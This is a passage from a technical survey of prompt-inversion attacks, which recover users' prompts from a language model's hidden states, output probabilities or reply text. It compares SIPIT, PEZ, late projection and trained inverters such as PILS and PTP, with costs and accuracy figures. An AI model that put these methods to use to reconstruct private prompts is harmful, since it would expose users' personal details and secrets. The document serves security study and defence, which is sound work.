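After every 50 proposals, SIPIT also moves $e$ onto the embedding of the nearest untried token. It clips the gradient norm to 1, as Słowikowski and Majewski do.

SIPIT is therefore a hybrid that uses gradient search to order the candidate tokens and a discrete check to identify the right one. A false solution delays the answer without changing it. In the squaring model, where tokens A, B and C are at −2, 0.5 and 1.8 and the observed state is 4, a search that starts at 1 moves towards the false solution at 2. The basic loop would return C, but SIPIT rejects C because its state is 3.24, then rejects B, whose state is 0.25, and accepts A, whose state is 4.

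In a real vocabulary, thousands of tokens could lie between a false solution and the true token. The regular jumps to an untried token may help by restarting the search elsewhere, though Nikolaou and colleagues describe the jumps only as a way to stabilise the search.

### How much the order matters

In the GPT-2 test mentioned earlier, Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SIPIT in random order. Of the 100 prompts, 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. HardPrompts, better known as PEZ, does not search one position at a time.

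| Method | Mean time per prompt | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT, gradient-guided order | 28 seconds | 100% |
| SIPIT, random order | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| HardPrompts (PEZ) | 6,133 seconds | 0% |

The gradient made the search about 140 times faster. Słowikowski and Majewski later ran the released code on 100 ten-token prompts and again recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token.

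Exhaustive search can be faster than the random-order result suggests. A random order tries about 25,000 tokens per position on average, so each check took about 8 milliseconds. That is typical of running one short input at a time, which leaves most of the processor idle. Running thousands of candidates together is much more efficient. With the recovered text cached, testing GPT-2's whole vocabulary at one position takes about 8.5 trillion arithmetic operations, or roughly a second on the A100 processor that Nikolaou and colleagues used, compared with 1.4 seconds per token for SIPIT.

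They also tested larger models, with the weights compressed to 4 bits. SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on both.

| Model | Vocabulary | Share tried per token | Candidates per token | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | about 61 | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 0.21% | about 269 | 549 seconds |

Nikolaou and colleagues think the nearly constant share confirms that the work grows in proportion to the vocabulary. The figures fit that, but they are weak evidence for a general rule because they come from only two models, which also differ in their training and embeddings.

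The number of candidates alone is also a poor measure of speed. SIPIT spent about 0.2 seconds on each candidate, or 55 seconds per token on Llama, partly because every proposal needs a gradient as well as a check, and each gradient step has to wait for the one before it. By a rough estimate, an A100 working at half its peak 16-bit speed could run all 128,255 tokens in batches in about 12 seconds. If so, trying every token would be faster than using SIPIT, even though SIPIT tries only one in 500.

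For ordinary text, using a language model to choose which tokens to try first takes less compute. Thomas and colleagues needed about 100 candidates per token, with one forward run for each. However, the ordering depends on the text being predictable, and a token chosen at random would on average be halfway down the list. SIPIT doesn't depend on predictability. It recovered all the 100-token GPT-2 prompts, averaging 146 seconds for text from the model's training data, 129 seconds for Wikipedia and 107 seconds for random tokens. The times varied a lot within each group, so the difference between random tokens and Wikipedia may be chance, but random text was clearly no harder. This matters for passwords and reference numbers, which are often what an attacker wants most.

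An attacker who does not know what kind of text to expect could alternate between the two orders. That would take at most about twice as many candidates as the better order alone.

### Whether the time is linear

Nikolaou and colleagues advertise SIPIT as running in linear time. Their theorem limits the number of candidates to $T|V|$ for a prompt of $T$ tokens, since the algorithm tries each vocabulary token at most once per position, but it does not limit the time each candidate takes. They acknowledge this in an appendix, where they derive a running time proportional to $T$ by assuming that the time per check stays bounded.

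That assumption depends on the implementation. Without caching, a check at position $t$ processes $t$ tokens, so trying one candidate at each position means processing

$$1+2+\dots+T=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which is not linear in $T$. For 50 tokens this is 1,275, about 25 times as many as with caching, which agrees well with the 20-fold gain that Thomas and colleagues measured.

Even with caching, attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In GPT-2 Small, this adds only about 22% to the computation for a check at position 1,024, the last the model accepts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the comparisons take as much computation as the rest of the layer only after about 27,000 tokens. Recovery time therefore grows almost linearly with prompt length for ordinary prompts and approaches quadratic growth for very long ones. SIPIT's timings fit this, at 1.4 seconds per token for 20-token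 prompts and 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per token for 100-token prompts of natural text.

The gradient-guided order also requires computation that the theorem leaves out, because SIPIT compares $e$ with the whole embedding matrix before each proposal. For GPT-2 Small, this takes about 39 million multiplications each time, nearly half as many as running one token through all 12 layers. In the worst case, where SIPIT tries every token at a position, the total number of multiplications for these comparisons grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

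The total time to recover prompts of 20 to 200 tokens rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, even though each check at a deeper layer takes more computation. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the search needs fewer steps at deep layers because the states there contain richer information.

### What the attacker must have

Both attacks need the hidden states at every position of one layer. If the state at one position is missing, the next state depends on two unknown tokens, and Llama-3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion pairs. *Cascade* (2025) takes advantage of this by splitting a prompt's positions among several servers, although it also extends vocabulary matching to work when some states are missing.

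The attacker also needs the weights of all the layers before the tap, and SIPIT needs gradients through them. The model must use causal attention. In a model such as BERT, where every position attends to the whole sentence, even the first hidden state depends on the last token, so the attacker can't search for each token separately.

### What one wrong token does

Suppose the attacker in the three-token example had chosen b at position 1. The candidates at position 2 would give 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2, while the observed state is 2.6. None matches, and the closest is a, at 2.2, so the attacker would get the second token wrong as well.

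In a real model, a wrong token likewise affects every later position through attention. Słowikowski and Majewski measured this on 2,000 GPT-2 prompts by adding up, from left to right, the squared error between each chosen token's state and the observed one. For prompts they recovered exactly, the total stayed around $10^{-11}$. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising, ending about ten orders of magnitude higher. An attacker can therefore see where a recovery went wrong without knowing the original text.

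Later tokens may still be correct after a wrong one, as in Qu and colleagues' airline review example. This depends largely on how the method chooses a token when no candidate passes. Thomas and colleagues, like Qu and colleagues, choose the token with the closest hidden state. Słowikowski and Majewski choose the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector, which by then has been optimised towards a hidden state that the wrong text cannot reproduce.

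The errors cluster within prompts. Across 450 ten-token prompts, 542 tokens (12%) were wrong. If the errors had been independent, only about 28% of the prompts would have had none, but 67% had none. The remaining prompts averaged 3.6 wrong tokens each. This pattern would occur if one wrong token caused errors in later ones, though some prompts may just be harder than others.

SIPIT's published pseudocode has no fallback for when no token passes the check. It adds nothing and moves on to the next position, which would leave the recovered text one token short and make every later check unreliable. The proof rules this out when the states are accurate enough and the tolerance is suitable. Otherwise, the attacker would have to raise the tolerance, or return to the previous position and continue the search past the token accepted there.

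Going back to try another token is practical only if few wrong tokens pass. Thomas and colleagues point out that if $M$ tokens passed at each position on average, the number of candidate texts would grow as $M^N$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens. With two per position, a 50-token prompt would have about $10^{15}$ candidates. Their near-perfect results suggest that a second token rarely passes. After a wrong choice, the search should soon reach a position where no token passes.

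## Projecting at every step or once at the end

A gradient search can project its embeddings to tokens after every step or only once at the end. Projecting once at the end keeps early rounding from disturbing the search. Słowikowski and Majewski compared the two schedules on 100 GPT-2 prompts in July 2026. The code that tested a token at every step recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster than their own late projection, which got 4 to 27 prompts wrong, depending on its settings.

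### Overwriting the vector can stall the search

The simplest early-projection schedule replaces the vector with the nearest token's embedding after each gradient step. This can trap the search, as the squaring model shows again with tokens A, B and C at −2, 0.5 and 1.8 and an observed state of 4. If the search starts at B, the gradient is −7.5, so a learning rate of 0.02 moves the vector to 0.65. B is still the nearest token, so projection returns the vector to 0.5. Every later step repeats this, so the search never leaves B.

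Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, write that in earlier methods for finding prompts, the vectors stop moving when the nearest embeddings are far away and the learning rate is poorly tuned. They also cite evidence against projecting only at the end, since rounding the finished vectors to the nearest tokens made the prompts much less effective.

Their method, PEZ, borrows a trick from training networks whose weights may take only a few values, such as 1 and −1. It keeps a continuous vector $P$ but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens $P'$:

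$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla L(P').$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Small steps now accumulate until the nearest token changes. In the toy model, PEZ moves from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.80, 0.95, 1.10 and finally 1.25, which is closer to C than to B.

PEZ still doesn't find A. The gradient at C is about −5.5, so each further step moves the vector up by 0.11, away from A. The answer stays C however long the search runs, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny move and the search has to jump from one token to another.

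*EDITOR* (2025), a method for text-to-image models, avoids projection during the search on the grounds that it displaces each step. PEZ does not move the stored vector onto a token, but it does update that vector with a gradient computed at its projection. If the vector has reached 2.5, its own gradient would pull it back towards 2, while the gradient at C pushes it further up. In return, PEZ always computes its loss on a real prompt. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) takes advantage of this by running PEZ for 3,000 steps and returning the best prompt found.

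### A prompt that works need not be the original

Wen and colleagues developed PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators. Given a picture, it searches for text whose encoding is close to the picture's in CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. On a collection of web images, its eight-token prompts produced images that scored 0.697 for similarity to the targets. A tool that combined a captioning model with a large bank of keywords scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens. Vectors optimised without any projection scored only 0.408, even though the image generator used the same text encoder as CLIP.

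*Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) calls its variant delayed projection. Like PEZ, the algorithm computes the loss at the nearest tokens on every step and delays only the replacement of the stored vector, although the name suggests a single projection at the end.

The methods differ in their loss and optimiser. Mahajan and colleagues use the image generator's own loss, which measures how well the model predicts noise added to the target image when given the prompt. At low noise levels, the prompt hardly affects this loss. For a picture of a snowy cabin, the prompt "Two dogs playing" gave nearly the same loss as the true prompt. They therefore use only the noisier half of the range of noise levels, and replace Adam with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients.

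On captioned photographs, this raised image similarity from PEZ's 0.72 to 0.77. Using all noise levels lowered it to 0.72, and using Adam lowered it to 0.65. With the projection schedule unchanged, the optimiser affected similarity more than the choice of noise levels did.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a method recovers text that someone actually typed, because many texts can evoke the same picture, while hidden-state inversion has only one right answer. The targets were photographs with no original prompt, and one of the successful results begins "pavilion pagoda depicted japanese resources bearing hilltop". PEZ's prompts likewise mix useful words such as "campfire" with gibberish.

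The GPT-2 test in which PEZ recovered no tokens was therefore a new use for it. Nikolaou and colleagues replaced the image loss with the distance between hidden states and set the number of steps to a quarter of the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For 20 tokens this is about 251,000 steps, so PEZ did not fail for lack of steps. But they kept SIPIT's step size, and PEZ searched all 20 positions at once. The result shows that this version of PEZ fails on hidden states, but not how much of the failure is due to where it computes the gradient.

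### One projection per position

Słowikowski and Majewski delay projection as long as a token-by-token attack allows. They start from the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2 Small and work through ten-token prompts from left to right.

1. Start a free vector at zero and place it after the tokens already recovered.
2. Adjust the vector by gradient descent for up to $K$ steps, stopping early if the loss falls below $10^{-4}$. The search never consults the vocabulary during this stage.
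3. List the $C$ tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the final vector, measured by the sum of absolute coordinate differences.
4. Run these tokens through the model, starting with the nearest, and accept the first whose hidden state matches the observed one. If none does, take the nearest token.

They tried three settings on web pages from the C4 collection, and the cheapest of them on Wikipedia as well.

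| Setting | Text | Steps $K$ | Candidates $C$ | Prompts | Exact match | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
| Baseline | C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

Running time grows almost in proportion to the step limit, so optimising a typical token must use most of the allowed steps. The median loss rises from each position to the next. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this partly to errors inherited from earlier positions, but two-thirds of the baseline prompts contained no errors. Later positions are probably harder even when the preceding text is right, which suggests that prompts much longer than ten tokens would be harder to recover.

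### More steps or more candidates?

The high-accuracy setting widened the candidate set and doubled the number of steps, and exact match rose from 66.9% to 97.5%. More steps alone raised it to about 84%, which accounts for about 17 of the 31 percentage points. Słowikowski and Majewski nevertheless credit the rise to the wider candidate set, and conclude that most of the baseline's errors were near misses.

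The wider set looks more important if one counts errors per position. An exact match requires ten correct choices in a row, so exact-match rates of 66.9%, 84% and 97.5% correspond to error rates of about 3.9%, 1.7% and 0.25% at each position when the earlier tokens are right. The extra steps removed slightly more than half of the errors, and the extra candidates then removed about 85% of the rest. These figures are approximate, since the runs used different numbers of prompts, and they don't show how much the wider set would have achieved with only 1,000 steps.

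"Near miss" is a generous term, because a list of 10,000 candidates covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and a token ranked 9,000th is not close to the vector. The search does recover some information about the token, since a random fifth of the vocabulary would contain the right one only 20% of the time.

The running time is also hard to justify. At the high-accuracy setting, the attack spends most of 27.5 seconds on a gradient search that lets it skip checking four-fifths of the vocabulary, although by the earlier estimate a comparable processor could check the whole vocabulary in about a second.

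### Why testing at every step is faster

Słowikowski and Majewski's test of the released SIPIT code used the same 100 C4 prompts as two of their late-projection runs.

| Method | Exact match | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late projection, baseline | 73% | 17.8 |
| Late projection, high accuracy | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

SIPIT tests a token at each step but rarely moves its vector onto one, although it has been described as projecting the vector at every step. It therefore avoids both the stalling caused by constant overwriting and PEZ's mismatch between vector and gradient.

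| Schedule | Where it computes the gradient | When the vector moves onto a token | When it tests tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | At a real token | After every step | Every step |
| PEZ and delayed projection | At the nearest real tokens | At the end | Every step |
| SIPIT | At the free vector | After every 50 proposals | Every step, one new token each time |
| Late projection | At the free vector | At the end | After the search, up to $C$ tokens |

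Much of SIPIT's speed comes from stopping as soon as a token matches. In Słowikowski and Majewski's runs, the right token had typically reached the top of the list well before step 300, but the search continued towards its limit of 1,000 or 2,000 steps. SIPIT also rules out each token that fails, so it can test the right token within about 20 proposals if that token is ranked 20th, even if the vector hardly moves. At the baseline's speed of roughly 18 milliseconds per step, 0.65 seconds would allow fewer than 40 steps.

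The accuracy gap has a similar explanation. SIPIT can test every token in the vocabulary, while late projection stops after $C$ candidates and accepts the nearest token. Limiting SIPIT to 2,000 candidates, or letting late projection check every token, would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the limit.

Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that future work could compromise by projecting to a token and testing it at intervals during the search. Testing one token takes a forward run, while a gradient step takes a forward and a backward run, so even testing at every step should increase the search's compute by only about half. When the search finds a token early, stopping there would save far more time than the tests add.

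Late projection is weaker still without a check against the hidden states. Thornton and colleagues' pipeline projects once by cosine similarity and can then repair broken word pieces and odd punctuation, or give digits priority where the text looks like a number. These changes make the text more plausible, but they can't determine which of two well-formed phone numbers was in the prompt.

### Detecting a failed recovery

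Słowikowski and Majewski see the main benefit of late projection in what they can measure afterwards. Once the attack has chosen a token $\hat x_i$ at each position, it can add up the remaining errors:

$$D_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert h(\hat x_1\dots\hat x_{i-1},\hat x_i)-A_i\rVert^2 .$$

They call each term the discrete loss because it uses the chosen token's real embedding instead of the optimised vector. As in the toy model, the optimised vector's own loss can be zero even when projection returns the wrong token.

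This is the total described earlier, which can be used to detect a failed GPT-2 recovery without the original text. It ends about ten orders of magnitude higher for a failed recovery than for an exact one.

The gap is so large because a correct token repeats the original computation, leaving only rounding error, while a wrong token produces a different state. Nikolaou and colleagues measured this difference in GPT-2 Small by separately appending each of 1,000 tokens to each of 100 prompts. After the last layer, the two closest states for a prompt were 4.64 apart on average, a squared difference of about 0.03 per coordinate. The total for exact recoveries was around $10^{-11}$. The full vocabulary will contain closer pairs than this sample, but they would have to be tens of thousands of times closer to be mistaken for rounding error.

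This failure signal does not depend on projecting late. SIPIT computes the same distance for every token it tests and only has to record the value for the token it accepts, although Słowikowski and Majewski write that projection at every step forfeits the signal. If no token in the vocabulary comes within the tolerance, SIPIT has detected a failure at that position before adding a wrong token to the text. PEZ could report its final loss in the same way, since that loss also comes from real tokens. SIPIT had no failures on the 100 shared prompts, which may make the signal look specific to the late-projecting method, which needed it more.

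Late projection gives a fuller record of the search. Because the search has no jumps and does not stop at the first match, one can follow the loss at each position and, when the true text is known, the rank of the right token at every step. These records can help explain why a search fails, but an attacker who only wants the prompt has little use for them.

### Which tokens fail, and why

In the baseline run, 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began with a space, and common function words failed most often. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to these words' embeddings being so close together that a tiny error can swap one word for another.

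The counts alone are weak evidence for this. Most tokens in English text begin with a space, including nine of the ten in "My friend is ill and cannot come to work today", and "the", "and" and "of" are among the most common words in the language. These tokens would top the list of failures even if every token were equally hard to recover. Failures per occurrence would be a more useful measure.

Earlier mistakes may also have caused many of the 542 wrong tokens. Only about 149 were the first error in their prompt, and the search for each of the other 393 started from text that was already wrong.

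Independent measurements support part of the geometric explanation. Li, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity*, trained a GPT-2 model on short stories, sorted its tokens into ten groups by frequency and measured the distance from each embedding to its 50 nearest neighbours in each group. The most frequent tenth lay closer together than tokens of medium frequency, and frequent tokens also had shorter embeddings. Two vectors of length $\ell$ at an angle $\theta$ are $2\ell\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so shorter embeddings are closer together at the same angle.

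The evidence on rare tokens is less clear. Li and colleagues found that they cluster too, whereas *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that rare words are widely scattered in BERT. If crowding makes tokens hard to recover, some very rare GPT-2 tokens should be hard to recover too, but a test on ordinary web pages would seldom include them.

Tests on different kinds of text also give conflicting evidence on whether uncommon words are easier to recover. The fast setting recovered 35% of the C4 prompts but only 10% of those from Wikipedia, which probably contain more names and technical terms. If such words were easier, the Wikipedia rate should be higher. However, SIPIT took less time on random tokens, most of which are uncommon, which suggests that uncommon tokens are easier. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of natural sentences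 cluster together, which flattens the loss, while those of random sequences are more isolated and give the search a clearer direction.

The answer matters for privacy. Słowikowski and Majewski infer that randomly generated passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose, but the list of function words that inversion failed to recover does not establish this.

A tiny error is also unlikely to have caused most baseline failures, because the attack checks 2,000 candidates. If the right token were anywhere on that list, its hidden state would match and the attack would normally accept it, so most of the tokens that failed must have ranked below 2,000th. Density could still contribute. When the search stops well short of the right embedding, many more tokens lie closer to the vector in a crowded region than in a sparse one, and the right token can fall thousands of places. That would also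 explain why extending the list to 10,000 candidates recovered so many of the failed tokens.

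## Trained models that translate hidden states or outputs into text

The methods described so far run a new search for every prompt. A trained inverter instead learns in advance from pairs of texts and the hidden states or outputs they produce, and then needs only one run per intercepted prompt. For most designs, an attacker can collect these pairs by submitting texts to the attacked model and observing the same kind of signal the inverter will translate. However, trained inverters rarely recover long prompts without an error.

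### Translating hidden states

Dong and colleagues treat hidden states as a foreign language and invert them with T5-base, a Google model of a kind often used for translation. Its encoder processes the input, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. A projection module first maps each hidden state into the space of vectors that T5's encoder normally takes. On states from the middle of GPT-2, adding this module improved F1 by 32.81%. T5 could also process the states without the module, so presumably the hidden states already had the same width as T5's input vectors, and the gain came from translating between the two sets of representations.

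They trained the inverter on one pass through Instruction-2M, a collection of about two million instructions, using states from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test prompts | Average length in tokens | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M, held out | 26 | 61.4% | 96.9% |
| NoRobots, general requests | 89 | 13.0% | 65.8% |
| Synthetic system prompts | 177 | 0% | 72.9% |

On familiar prompts, the inverter recovered a larger share of texts perfectly than Embedding Recovery did from layer 2 of Llama-2 (52.6%), although the two methods attacked different models. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the other two collections to prompt length and unfamiliar text. Unfamiliarity seems to affect F1 more than length does, because the synthetic prompts had a higher F1 than the NoRobots prompts despite being twice as long.

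### What the training texts contribute

Dong and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain why unfamiliar text causes trouble. For observed states $A$, the inverter looks for the prompt $x$ that maximises

$$p(x\mid A)\ \propto\ p(A\mid x)\,p(x).$$

Here $p(A\mid x)$ measures how well the states fit a prompt, and $p(x)$ is how probable the prompt is before the attacker sees the states. They argue that the attacked model fixes the first factor, so the attacker should improve the second by collecting texts similar to the victim's prompts.

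The advice is sound, but the argument leaves out a step. If the states determine the prompt, $p(A\mid x)$ is zero for every prompt except the right one, so $p(x)$ makes no difference unless it is zero for the right prompt. The training texts matter because the inverter also has to estimate $p(A\mid x)$ from them, and its estimate is imprecise. Suppose it estimates that the states are three times as likely under "boyfriend" as under "friend", but "friend" was ten times as common in similar training sentences. The odds are then ten to three for "friend", even if the prompt said "boyfriend". A discrete check avoids this error by computing the states for both words.

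An inverter trained on the 9,485 general requests in NoRobots, using the hidden states of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, reached an F1 of 90.8% on long mental-health questions but only 60.4% on long coding prompts. On a smaller Llama model, training for ten epochs instead of three improved the results on health questions but not on code.

In one failed recovery, the output for a database table was a long run of placeholders for unknown symbols. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such tables in the training data. But T5 also uses this placeholder for characters missing from its vocabulary, so more data might not have helped.

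### One classifier for all positions

The attacker receives the hidden states in order, one per token, so recovering the prompt is easier than translation. The attacks in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* therefore use a classifier, a six-layer network that takes one hidden state and outputs one token from the vocabulary.

This works because the state at position $i$ depends mostly on the token at that position:

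$$A_i = g(t_i) + \epsilon(t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $g(t_i)$ is much larger than the shift $\epsilon$ caused by earlier tokens. The paper compares "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After one layer of GPT-2 or Llama-3.2, the states differ strongly at the fourth position and only slightly at the later ones. States for the same token thus form a cluster, and the classifier learns the boundaries between clusters.

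The paper's three attacks differ in what text the attacker has and how many tokens the attacker can run through the model. The costs below are for Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model, at the prices Google charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Attacker's own text | Tokens queried | Cost | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the prompts | 2.4 million | $3.00 | over 90% at every layer tested |
| A different kind | 73.2 million | $91.44 | 81–98% on prompts with personal details |
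| None | 32,064 to 513,024 | $0.04 to $0.64 | 87–100% after the first layer, 13–48% after the last |

The classifier is less accurate on text unlike its training data, mainly because that text contains tokens the training data lacks. A classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text from layer 32 of a 36-layer GPT-2, but only 61% in a set of questions, where about a quarter of the tokens were missing from the training data. An attacker can reduce this problem by placing each missing token at the end of 256 random sequences, running them through the model and adding the resulting states to the training set. This typically raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points and accounts for most of the extra computation. The paper's summary gives the attack's accuracy as above 90%, but on the prompts with personal details it fell to between 81% and 86% with states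 taken after the last layer.

An attacker with no text runs the whole vocabulary through the model in random order, which gives at least one example state per token. The attacker then labels the intercepted states that are clearly closest to one token's examples, adds them to the examples and trains a classifier on the enlarged set. For states that remain uncertain, a separate language model chooses among the five nearest tokens. The summary's figure for this attack, "typically above 50%", is correct for the earlier layers but not for the last one.

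Qu and colleagues tested only trained inverters designed for other signals. In these results, an inverter built for hidden states at every position does far better. It also works on BERT, where token-by-token inversion is impossible.

It is still much less exact than vocabulary matching. If each token independently had a 90% chance of being correct, only about one 50-token prompt in 200 would be entirely correct.

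### Long prompts

According to the classifier paper, decoders that write whole sentences struggle with long prompts for two reasons. Training them on long texts takes more data and computation than most attackers have, and earlier inverters of this kind often handled no more than about 15 tokens. A decoder also builds on its own output, so one wrong word can lead to others. In one test, three inverters that differed only in their random starting weights had to continue an image-generator prompt after "ash thorp octane". The original prompt continued "photo real organic line 3d glowing". One inverter wrote "book" and ended with "at the University", while another wrote "picture" and ended with "Story".

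Neither problem rules out long prompts. Dong and colleagues' inverter reached an F1 of 81.6% on inputs of about 1,000 tokens, with fewer than 10,000 training examples. It did best when they limited training sequences to 256 tokens, and worse with a limit of 1,024. Hidden states for every position may stop errors from spreading, because they still provide good evidence about the next word after the decoder gets one wrong.

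Dong and colleagues themselves write that generative inverters can "hardly scale to longer prompts". Their Token Basis Selection reached 97.9% on the longest mental-health questions, while the inverter reached 88.8% on a larger set of them. Optimised text contains stray foreign tokens that a reader notices, whereas the inverter's text looks clean but may lack whole sentences from the middle or end of the prompt. A classifier cannot skip sentences in this way because it outputs one token for every state.

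### From next-token probabilities

An attacker who sees only the model's next-token probabilities does not have one vector per prompt token, so a classifier of this kind cannot work, though the attacker can still search for a prompt that reproduces the probabilities. Morris and colleagues introduced Logit2Text, the first trained inverter for these probabilities, in 2023. It takes the probabilities for the first token of the reply, one per vocabulary entry, splits them into pieces as wide as T5's input vectors, and trains T5 to write the prompt from them.

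Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, compress this signal so that the inverter can take in many steps of the reply. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, with $D$ numbers, and let $w_i$ be the row of the output matrix for token $i$. The softmax divides every token's score by the same sum, which cancels when one subtracts two log-probabilities:

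$$\log p_i-\log p_j=(w_i-w_j)\cdot h .$$

With one token $j$ as a fixed reference, $D$ other tokens give $D$ linear equations for the $D$ numbers in $h$. The attacker does not know the rows $w_i$, so they get $h$ multiplied by an unknown matrix. That matrix is the same for every prompt, so the inverter can learn to work with it. In practice, Nazir and colleagues use 100 extra tokens because some rows are nearly linearly dependent on others. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that one step requires about 4,600 probabilities, compared with 100,277 for Logit2Text.

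The PILS method passes the compressed vectors from successive steps to T5. The table shows exact-match scores against Llama-2-7B-Chat for held-out prompts from the training collection and for two collections not used to train the inverters. Output2Prompt, an earlier inverter, uses only the text of replies.

| Inverter | Steps in the test | Instruction-2M | Coding tasks | Chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
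| Logit2Text | 1 | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Logit2Text, tuned for this model | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Output2Prompt | text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

More steps help because a model's reply tends to repeat or paraphrase the prompt. In one example, the word "afraid" could be recovered only once the reply had reached "fear". Steps beyond the number used in training also help. An inverter trained on 16 steps went from 23.4% to 56.7% on coding tasks when it received 32.

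PILS did better on unfamiliar coding tasks than on the kind of prompt it was trained on. In terms of Bayes' theorem, output that fits one prompt much better than the others can outweigh that prompt's poor match to the training texts. Replies to coding requests often begin by restating the task, which makes them unusually clear evidence of the prompt.

The inverter is much less accurate on models other than the one it was trained on. Nazir and colleagues converted other models' probabilities into the inverter's input format, but F1 on instructions still fell from 84.2% to 47.4% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and to 37.7% for Mistral-7B. Output2Prompt reached 61.0% on Mistral, perhaps because an inverter trained on text replies has to learn features that models share.

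### From the text of a reply

Suhail and colleagues replace the collected training texts with texts that the attacked model generates. Their method, previous-token prediction (PTP), has four steps.

1. Give the model each token in its vocabulary as a one-token prompt and let it continue at random to 256 tokens.
2. Reverse the order of the tokens in every sequence.
3. Train a new language model from scratch to predict the next token of the reversed text, which is the previous token of the original.
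4. Fine-tune it on 400 real prompts with the attacked model's replies, also reversed.

To invert a reply, the attacker reverses it, has the new model continue it, and reverses the continuation. Sampling several continuations gives several possible prompts. When the original prompt was a question about finding out competitors' prices, one of seven samples matched it exactly.

For Qwen3-0.6B, one round of step 1 produces about 38 million tokens and takes roughly an hour on an A100 processor. Suhail and colleagues found that the 400 real prompts alone were not enough to learn the inverse, so most of the ability to invert comes from the synthetic text.

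PTP scores 64.8% for "exact match" on 100 test prompts, against 25.4% for the best version of Output2Prompt. This score is probably the average share of tokens in the right position, because the unrounded figure, 64.77%, cannot be a share of 100 whole prompts. The token F1 scores also seem to depend on position. Output2Prompt scores 21.0% for F1 but 69.9% on a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and an F1 that ignored order could hardly be so much lower.

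The longest-shared-sequence score, unlike these measures, allows for shifted words, and Output2Prompt scores slightly higher on it than PTP (69.9% against 67.0%). PTP may therefore be better at reproducing a prompt exactly but no better at recovering its words.

### The attacked model as decoder

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, train only the encoding half of an inverter and use the attacked model, with its weights frozen, as the decoder. A T5 encoder turns the reply into vectors, a linear layer maps these to the width of the attacked model's input embeddings, and the attacked model generates the prompt from them. The method requires the attacked model's weights, and gradients through that model during training, even though it recovers the prompt from the reply's text alone.

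Training first moves the encoder's vectors for replies to the same prompt closer together and those for replies to different prompts further apart. It then continues on pairs of replies and prompts. Across eight collections of user prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method reached an exact-match rate of 10.4%, against 4.0% for Output2Prompt, and equalled Output2Prompt's performance with only 20 to 30% of the data.

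Ye and colleagues attribute this to an "invariant latent space", meaning that the internal representations that lead from prompt to reply also help recover the prompt from the reply. Their ablation supports this only modestly. When they replaced the decoder with Qwen2, which had not produced the replies, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4 and exact match from 6.65% to 6.55%. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a capable pretrained decoder, whichever model it is.

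### When training pays off

Training PILS took about a week on four graphics processors, and the stored probabilities for 16 steps of two million replies fill more than 500 gigabytes. Ye and colleagues' encoder took three hours to train on eight processors. Vocabulary matching recovers a 50-token prompt in two minutes, so on comparable hardware it could recover around 700 such prompts in the same 24 processor-hours. An attacker who has the weights and all the hidden states therefore gains little from training an inverter unless they expect to invert many prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues also describe trained inverters as computationally demanding and their output as approximate, but add that most of these inverters work from different signals and are not directly comparable with SIPIT.

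For an attacker without the weights, a trained inverter may be the only option, and the main risk is that it produces fluent text with no sign that the content is wrong. One prompt in the classifier paper's tests asked which day of the week 7 November 1960 fell on. A sentence-writing inverter working from the last layer of Llama-3.2 produced a well-formed request about 1 January 2020. The classifier's version was clumsy and repetitive but had the right date. PTP once turned a question about coordinating prices with competitors into one about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier".

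### Proposing with one model, checking with another

An attacker who has the weights can catch these errors by testing individual tokens. A classifier could rank the vocabulary for each hidden state, and the attacker would run the tokens through the model in that order until one reproduced the state. If the classifier's first choice were right 90% of the time, nine positions in ten would need only one check.

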